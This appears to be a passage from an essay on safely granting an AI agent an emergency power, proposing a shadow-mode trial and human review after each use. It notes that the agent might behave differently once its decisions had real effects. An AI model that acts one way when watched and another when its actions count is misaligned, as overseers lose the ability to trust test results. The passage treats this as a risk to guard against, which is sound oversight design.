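Before giving the agent any new power, the company could test the clause for several months. The agent would write the record and say what it would have done, while the server stayed connected and the engineers handled the incident as usual. If the agent invoked the clause on nights when the engineers saw no emergency, the company would learn this without an outage. Good results would be weaker evidence than bad ones, because the agent might behave differently once its decisions had effects. The company should therefore start with a single permitted act and suspend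 the clause after each use until someone has reviewed that use.
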